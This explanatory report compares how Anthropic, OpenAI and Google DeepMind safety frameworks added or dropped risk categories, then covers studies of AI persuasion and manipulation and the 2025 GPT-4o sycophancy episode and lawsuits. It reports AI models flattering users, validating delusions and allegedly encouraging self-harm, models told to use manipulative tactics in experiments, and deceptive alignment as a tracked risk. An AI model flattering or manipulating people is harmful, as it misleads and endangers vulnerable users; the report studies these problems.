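In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a few trusted organisations (El Colombiano, *¿Miedo por la IA?*, 2026). The main concern was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for that skill, so the restriction was probably voluntary.

The policy allowed this choice. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, explicitly said that Anthropic could pause development or take other measures even when the policy did not require them. Anthropic could therefore act on a danger before agreeing on a threshold. It could also have released the model to everyone without breaking a commitment about hacking, since the policy had no hacking trigger to create one.

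### Counting the additions

The table lists the main changes to what the three companies' frameworks cover. It leaves out changes that affected only governance or security.

| Date | Document | Category | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | AI research; autonomous replication | AI research added; replication reduced to a checkpoint | Models that do AI research could speed up development unpredictably |
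| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Deceptive alignment | Added | First edition mostly covered misuse; the field should prepare |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Biosecurity | Widened to CBRN | None in the announcement; named as a candidate in 2024 |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Autonomy | Removed | None in the announcement |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | CBRN weapons | New level for help to state programmes | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
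| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | AI research | Split into two levels | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Whole list | Persuasion removed; autonomy narrowed to self-improvement | Persuasion handled through usage policies; five criteria for tracking |
| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Harmful manipulation | Added | Builds on the company's own research |
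| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Deceptive alignment | Renamed misalignment and made illustrative | Approach still at an early stage |
| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Cyberattack | Two levels cut to one | To focus on the most critical threats |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Added as a separate threat | Tests could no longer confidently rule out the AI research threshold |
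| Apr 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | CBRN weapons | Tracked level added | To spot less extreme risks sooner |
| Apr 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Misalignment | Merged with AI research; level 1 became a tracked level, level 2 removed | To spot less extreme risks sooner |
| Apr–May 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 and 3.3 | AI research; new weapons | Thresholds redefined | Clearer wording; closer fit to the threat |

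A risk category counts as added here if the framework did not previously treat that kind of harm separately and now sets a threshold for it or requires an assessment of it. By this definition, Anthropic has added AI research and misalignment, and Google DeepMind has added deceptive alignment and manipulation. OpenAI's research categories don't count, because OpenAI promises only to study them.

From each framework's first edition to the end of August 2026, Google DeepMind's had existed for 2.29 years, Anthropic's for 2.95 and OpenAI's for 2.70. The average rate is therefore

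$$\frac{4}{2.29+2.95+2.70} \approx 0.50$$

additions per framework per year, or one every two years. Google DeepMind's rate is 0.87, Anthropic's is 0.68 and OpenAI's is zero.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as an addition. Developers also added three new levels within existing categories: Anthropic's threshold for state weapons programmes, its extra level for AI research, and Google DeepMind's tracked level for weapons. Counting these brings the total to seven and the rate to 0.88. Another five changes renamed, widened, narrowed or merged existing entries. Counting those too brings the total to twelve and the rate to 1.51, three times the original figure. Google DeepMind made four of those five changes, so its rate rises to about three a year, even though it has the same number of domains as in 2024.

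Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) counts four domains and describes misalignment separately, as an exploratory approach. By that count, misalignment became a full domain only in April 2026, and the company reached the same total fourteen months later than if the exploratory approach counts as a domain.

Over the same period, the companies removed or demoted three categories: autonomy at Google DeepMind, replication at Anthropic and persuasion at OpenAI. The three lists combined therefore grew by only one category. OpenAI dropped persuasion five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation, which is much the same risk.

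### What prompted the additions

All four came after *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al.), published in May 2023, four months before the first framework. The paper listed AI development, deception, and persuasion and manipulation among the dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. Some people therefore knew about these hazards when the lists omitted them. The paper also named political strategy, which still has no separate threshold in any of the three frameworks.

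Test results helped prompt one addition, Anthropic's misalignment category. Misalignment was already a known risk, but the tests could no longer rule it out, so Anthropic examined it directly.

No incident produced a new category in these three frameworks. The Hugging Face breach was a cyberattack, which OpenAI already tracked.

Regulation may have influenced Google DeepMind's decision on manipulation, although the company did not give it as a reason. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also covers harmful manipulation, appeared two months before version 3.0. In that version, Google DeepMind said its yearly review checked how well the framework managed "systemic risk", the EU's term. It changed the phrase to "significant and severe risk" in version 3.1.

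### Why a low rate is weak evidence

A developer might add few categories because its list is nearly complete, or because it rarely looks for new ones. Readers can't tell which from the count, since the companies do not publish the risks they consider and reject. A team that examined forty possible risks and accepted one would have the same count as a team that examined only that one.

The similarity between the lists is also less reassuring than it looks. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and tagging some, then making a second catch and seeing how many already have tags. If the first catch contains $n_1$ fish, the second contains $n_2$, and $m$ of those have tags, the estimated total is

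$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The capture-recapture formula is unreliable here because the two lists were not compiled independently, as it requires. Google DeepMind has four domains, and OpenAI has three tracked categories, all of which overlap with Google DeepMind's. The formula therefore gives $4 \times 3 / 3 = 4$, as if no category were missing from Google DeepMind's list. But Google DeepMind cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks in its own, and it thanked METR for its expertise in the first edition. Companies that learn from one another will produce similar lists however many hazards they have all overlooked.

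How often new categories appear also depends on what the publisher counts as a risk. China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes from a national standards committee, not a developer, and has no comparable severity threshold. Version 1.0, from September 2024, divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Version 2.0, a year later, added a third group for wider effects on society, including emotional dependence on AI that imitates human interaction. None of the three companies has a category for this. Adding it was easier for the committee, because naming a risk in a guidance document does not oblige a developer to test for it or hold back a model.

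Developers can respond to a danger without adding a category, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. On 30 November 2026, it also delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Neither decision adds to the count, but both kept a model from the public for a time, which few of the changes in the table are known to have done.

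## Persuasion: a risk that some developers list and others dropped

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Both companies were aware of this hazard, so their lists differ because they judged it differently.

### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. OpenAI worried in 2023 that a model could produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness for almost nothing, so it defined the levels by comparison with people:

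- Low: the model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- Medium: it matches typical human material, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- High: it matches a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections.
- Critical: it can convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. OpenAI called this a superhuman threat and a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

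A High rating after safeguards would have blocked a release, but OpenAI would have struggled to tell when a model had reached it. An evaluator can recruit random people for the Medium comparison, but it is hard to know whom to recruit as a country-wide change agent for the High one.

### Why OpenAI dropped the category

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" in the framework, but did not specify which of the five criteria they failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. As examples of its own contribution, it cited its work on standards for showing where digital content came from and its support for state legislation on the subject in Florida and California.

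OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views. The company's policies also ban political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and its staff investigate misuse such as covert influence operations. These measures can address who is using a model and for what, which a capability threshold can't. But an investigation starts only after someone has begun to misuse the model, whereas a threshold can delay the model's release.

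In 2023, the persuasion category included tests for deception and for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. Both appear in the 2025 research categories, deception as a way of undermining safeguards and social engineering as part of a long autonomous attack. No category now covers a model's effect on what the public believes.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said OpenAI's decision ignored context, since persuasion might be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights AI-manipulated content, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about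 a pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models get closer to posing it.

An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous defended the change. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, because the risk is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Goldman and Kahn also pointed out that persuasiveness is not necessarily dangerous, citing an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

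Mowshowitz objected that persuasion had not even become a research category. He had considered its inclusion one of the best things about the 2023 framework, and other developers' frameworks lacked it at the time. He accepted that society has to deal with many forms of persuasion, but argued that no society-wide response could cope with a model at the old Critical level, even with advance warning. His argument about the Critical level is convincing, but it does not show that any model was close to that level.

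### Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold

To reach Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, a model must be able to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions. The change must also be likely to cause extra harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The company does not say how large a change counts as substantial.

Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is still early, and says it may change the definition substantially. It recommends only moderate security for the weights of models that reach the threshold. It reasons that this kind of harm develops relatively slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse, so security measures that greatly slowed innovation would not be justified.

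OpenAI had also cited society's ability to respond, but as a reason to handle persuasion outside its framework. Google DeepMind treated that ability as a reason for lighter security, but kept the threshold and still listed manipulation as a risk domain in April 2026.

A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new tests for manipulation, including studies with human participants (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*). King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company bases its testing of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on this work.

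### Testing manipulation on 10,101 people

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues published the methods and detailed results in March 2026, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

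Each participant first gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, two investment funds or two dietary supplements. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of three groups of roughly equal size:

- The baseline group read cards that favoured one side, with no AI involved.
- A second group chatted with a model that had a hidden goal of winning them over. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
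- A third group chatted with a model that had the same kind of goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, for instance, and could give up or risk part of their bonus payment. At the end, the researchers explained that the organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious.

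Gemini was most effective on finance, where both versions changed more minds than the cards and got more people to invest their bonus. It also beat the cards on most public policy measures, but was least effective on health. There, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen an opinion people already held. The health cards were unusually effective, which may partly explain this. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

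Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often Gemini used manipulative tactics. They used another language model, checked against human ratings, to search the policy conversations for eight such tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it did not.

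More manipulation did not reliably make the model more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues measured four outcomes in each of the three subjects and report a clear advantage for the explicitly manipulative version on only two of the twelve: strengthening opinions about investments and reversing opinions about supplements. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, while those that maligned another group were more likely to. These are correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the difference. For example, a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

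The success measure counts everyone whose opinion or behaviour moved in the intended direction, whether because of a manipulative tactic or a good argument. It therefore measures persuasion, which is broader than the harm that Google DeepMind's threshold describes.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three of four experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell people which kind of persuader they had.

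The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table shows their effect compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further AI moved people than they did.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Human effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
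| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research in total, and practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues supplied a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During coaching, the debaters saw how the AI had been instructed and what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance.

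AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely predicted persuasion, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at noticing a persuader's false claims.

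The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a fundraising firm. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, about three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants from all four experiments again in September 2026. In the three policy experiments, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on the people who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

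On OpenAI's 2023 scale, AI exceeded one of the examples of Medium persuasion, because it moved attitudes nearly three times as far as randomly chosen people did. Whether it reached High depends on whether a champion debater counts as a country-wide change agent. It was well short of Critical, because 52 per cent of people who began opposed to a policy still did not support it after talking to AI, and supporting a policy is much easier than acting against one's own interests.

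### Whether the hazard can be measured

The two studies weaken the objection that nobody can test persuasion before release. Researchers can randomly assign people to a model or a comparison group and measure what they believe and do afterwards. These tests are arguably more direct than the biology questions many developers use to assess whether a model can help with weapons, because they measure the model's effect on people.

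Studies with human participants are also slow and expensive. A developer that releases models often would struggle to recruit thousands of people in several countries for each release. An automated count of manipulative tactics would be much cheaper, but Akbulut and colleagues found that it does not reliably predict success. Counting factual claims might predict it better, but would give a high score to any model that explains things thoroughly, including a good tutor.

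A single score would not be enough either, because Gemini's success varied between finance and health, and between India and the other two countries. To choose the right test, a developer would need to know where people will use a model and for what. Both studies were also limited to text conversations with paid volunteers. They did not test spoken persuasion, repeated conversations over months, or persuasion by someone the participant already trusts.

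### From changed minds to severe harm

Neither study shows harm close to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they measure small decisions and have to estimate the larger harms.

A simple calculation shows what that estimate would require. Suppose someone uses a model to argue against a vaccine. The expected number of extra deaths is roughly

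$$D = N \times p \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of people the model talks to, $p$ is the share who refuse the vaccine as a result, and $r$ is the extra risk of death for each person who refuses. If the model talks to a million people, persuades 1 per cent, and refusal adds a risk of one in a thousand, the result is 10 deaths. With the same persuasiveness and 300 million people, it is 3,000.

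Only $p$ depends directly on the model's persuasiveness, and neither experiment measured $p$ for a decision this serious. The number of people reached depends on the deployment context. An outside group might struggle to get a million strangers to chat for 14 minutes, the typical length of the policy conversations. A company whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users would find it much easier, as would anyone who could secretly change that chatbot's instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that in mass persuasion generally, the number of people exposed can matter more than how persuasive each message is.

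Measuring severity in deaths and dollars also leaves out much of what worried OpenAI about persuasion in 2023. A foreign government could use a model to swing a close election without killing anyone, and there is no agreed way to put a dollar value on the result. Persuasion looks like a small risk by these measures partly because they do not count damage to democracy.

### Why the two companies reached different answers

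The companies made their decisions before either study appeared, but the same evidence could support both decisions because the companies apply different rules. The fading effects in the follow-up would count against listing persuasion under OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, although an election result lasts even if voters later change their minds. Google DeepMind has no such requirement, and its undefined "severe scale" can more easily include harms that are hard to count than OpenAI's numerical threshold can.

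OpenAI still lists manipulation as a hazard in its Frontier Governance Framework, the companion document it wrote to meet legal requirements, but does not treat it as a reason to delay a model under its main framework.

A threshold also does not guarantee that a company's models will behave better. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, followed up tests of how often models try to persuade people of conspiracy theories and other extreme positions. In August 2025, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had almost always tried to do so on controversial and conspiratorial topics. By the follow-up, GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had got worse, even though Google DeepMind was the only one of the three companies with a threshold for manipulation.

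## ChatGPT in 2025: flattery, emotional reliance and self-harm

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk for sixteen months before dropping it from its framework, but it has never tracked the risk of a chatbot harming people by agreeing with them. On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing the revised framework, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering.

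Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by giving answers that look better to the person judging them without being better. As well as flattering users, the updated GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

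### How the update went wrong

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Three days later, it published a longer account that also covered its tests and its decision to release the update.

When OpenAI updates a model, it has the model write responses to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory, the information ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations.

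Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest response at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight, the honest response scores higher overall, at 0.76 to 0.63. If its weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering response scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.64, and training starts to favour flattery without anyone intending it.

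### The tests that looked good

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests covered maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users, although some covered answers to questions about suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. They seemed to like the update.
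- Experienced staff chatted with the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that it felt slightly off.

None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But the company had not told its hands-on testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

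OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, and it also used those ratings to help judge the update in the A/B test. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, such a test makes a more flattering model look like an improvement.

OpenAI put good results from automated tests and a user trial ahead of the unease of a few testers, which it later described as the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought its biggest mistake was to let those results overrule the testers' "vibe checks". This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be harmless, so it is hard to know how much weight their doubts deserved.

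OpenAI quickly withdrew the new version. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Any user could notice the flattery, which probably helped, but someone whose delusions a chatbot is confirming is much less likely to complain.

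### The lawsuits

OpenAI withdrew the update but kept GPT-4o, and the lawsuits that followed concern the model more generally. In August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had died by suicide on 11 April, two weeks before the update. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Oregon, which later filed its own lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that Adam wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, and that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting this happen (Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026)).

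OpenAI denied the Raines' allegations. It argued that if there was a cause, it was at least partly Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, including what it called "unforeseeable use".

More families sued that November. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). Lawyers soon asked a court to coordinate eight cases, five of them over deaths. The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Three of the five were adults, so better protection for children would not have covered them.

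Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him and eventually convinced him that she was trying to kill him (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In another case, parents allege that GPT-4o coached their daughter to stop taking her epilepsy medication and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed she had stopped. She died in February 2026, a day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

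All of these claims are unproven. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but it is much harder to establish whether someone would have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently.

### Small rates and 800 million users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious distress in their conversations with ChatGPT. It published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) as shares of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, as Zeff (2025) reported in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The number of people affected is

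$$N = U \times p$$

where $U$ is the number of weekly users and $p$ is the share who show the sign.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

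Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The total is between 1.2 million and 2.96 million people a week.

These estimates are rough because small detection errors can greatly distort the count of something rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just 0.1 per cent of the people who had shown no sign of suicidal planning, it would add about 800,000 people to the count, equal to two-thirds of the 1.2 million. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. The method will also miss some people.

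The table counts people in distress, many of whom would have been in distress even without ChatGPT. Talking to it may have helped some of them. Estimating the harm would also require knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly and how much difference a bad response makes. If it responded badly to one in a hundred of the people who showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI reported that its latest update had cut unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by an estimated 65 per cent, but did not say how many remained.

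The number of users matters as much as the rate. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in April. If the rates stayed the same, growth to 800 million by October would have raised every number in the table by 60 per cent without any change to the model.

### Who had seen it coming

Sycophancy was a familiar problem by 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, found it in all five AI assistants tested. The paper also found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. So about eighteen months before the April update, anyone who trained a model on users' ratings had reason to expect more flattery.

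Psychiatrists had also raised the risk of delusions before the harm occurred. Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no cases to report, so this was a hypothesis.

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT use with 981 participants. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

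In a randomised trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less, whichever version they had. The voice versions initially seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. The researchers randomised the version and the type of conversation, but participants largely chose how long to spend, so the trial can't establish that heavy use caused the loneliness. Lonely people may have talked to ChatGPT more. The trial didn't examine psychosis or suicide, but it showed that a developer could measure emotional dependence with ordinary questionnaires.

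OpenAI acknowledged in May that it was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made this part of its release process. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. OpenAI had not updated its tests to reflect this change in deployment context. This is the mildest of the three senses in which a hazard can be unforeseen, because people knew about the hazard, including people at OpenAI, but the release tests omitted it.

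OpenAI tested how its models answered questions about suicide before releasing them, so it is hard to argue that such conversations were unforeseeable in general. This does not strictly contradict the company's "unforeseeable use" defence, which concerns how one person used ChatGPT. OpenAI has a better case that the way its safeguards failed was hard to foresee, because a test that checks the answer to a single message can't detect a safeguard that works at first and weakens over hundreds of messages. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was working to make its protections reliable in long conversations and across separate ones.

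### Why no capability threshold applied

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and the April update mostly changed its manner. Agreeing with someone requires no new skill, and none of OpenAI's three tracked categories measures sycophancy. Even the old persuasion category would have fit poorly, because it rated a model's ability to change people's minds, whereas a sycophantic model can do harm by strengthening what a person already thinks.

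This kind of hazard can change greatly while a model's ability stays much the same. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant, which had become ChatGPT's default model. On a new test of conversations with people who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27 to 93 per cent, while accuracy on a test of factual knowledge fell slightly, from 46 to 44 per cent. Measured against a capability threshold, the two versions would have looked roughly the same.

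The low risk per user also makes the harm hard to find in a trial. About one user in 1,400 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If 10,000 people tried an update for a week, that would be about seven people, too few for their reactions to noticeably change the average. They might also give the model a thumbs-up for agreeing with them.

The known harm was also too small to meet the severity threshold in OpenAI's framework. The lawsuits allege dozens of deaths and injuries at most, and the threshold starts at thousands. Nobody has a reliable count of the people ChatGPT has harmed, so the true number could be much higher or lower. But a developer that applied the threshold to the known cases would have excluded this hazard.

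### Other policies and orphan risks

Defenders of OpenAI's framework can accept all of this and repeat Sandhini Agarwal's point that the framework is meant for catastrophes and is not the company's only protection. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, its safety tests included suicide and self-harm, and the company withdrew the April update faster than any framework process would have required.

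This is a good reason to keep flattery out of a catastrophe framework, but it's less convincing as an account of how well the other policies worked. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but didn't test for breaches, and it studied emotional reliance but didn't let the findings affect a release. OpenAI conceded that its process for reviewing general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the risks it tracked.

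Andrew Maynard, a researcher who studies risk and innovation, has a name for hazards in this position. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), he compares the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identifies four filters that determine which risks tend to survive in the frameworks companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. A risk that does not survive becomes an orphan risk. The company may still work on it, but at its own discretion, without published thresholds or responses it has committed to in advance. (Maynard discloses that Anthropic's Fable 5 model wrote an earlier version of the paper, which he then rewrote himself.)

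Maynard's main example is persuasion, a risk that OpenAI dropped in 2025 and brought back a year later as harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework. He sees little evidence that the risk suddenly grew in between, and attributes its return to regulators. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it.

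Of his filters, severity explains the omission in the ChatGPT case well. Competitive cost may have played a part, since the people who tried the flattering version liked it. Measurability is a weaker explanation, because OpenAI produced tests for emotional reliance and delusions within months of deciding it wanted them. Regulators' lists can omit risks too: the legal document that brought manipulation back has no category for emotional reliance or for a chatbot that reinforces delusions.

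Maynard proposes that companies define risk as a threat to something people value, instead of only as a probability of severe harm. This definition would cover a teenager's health or a family's trust in a product. But almost any technology threatens something somebody values, so a company using it would still have to decide which threats could stop a release.

### What OpenAI now tests

After the April episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat personality, deception, reliability and hallucination (made-up information) as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. The second commitment goes further because OpenAI could stop an update when a tester was uneasy about it, before anyone had named the problem.

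In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it said applied safety rules more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). In October, it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models, alongside its longstanding tests for suicide and self-harm.

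The August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 87 and 81 per cent on the existing self-harm tests. When OpenAI later ran its new tests on the same model, it scored 51 per cent on emotional reliance and 27 per cent on mental health. The new scores are lower partly because OpenAI built those tests around cases that its models were getting wrong, so they do not represent typical conversations. Still, OpenAI had no standard test for emotional reliance or mental health when it released the model, more than three months after withdrawing the flattering update.

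Clinicians also compared the October version with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found that the October version gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable responses on mental health, 52 per cent fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42 per cent fewer on emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was good only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

All these figures come from OpenAI, and outside testing has been less favourable. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated a later product, ChatGPT for Teens, an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's report on Oregon's complaint, the chatbot was given more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, and a quarter of the time it offered no hotline, no named professional and no medical resource.

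### The courts and the law in late 2026

In early February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI and recommended that they continue in that city (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). By 1 December, the number had reached 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court, where a judge ruled in April that a similar case under way in California's courts was not reason enough to dismiss the estate's. No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

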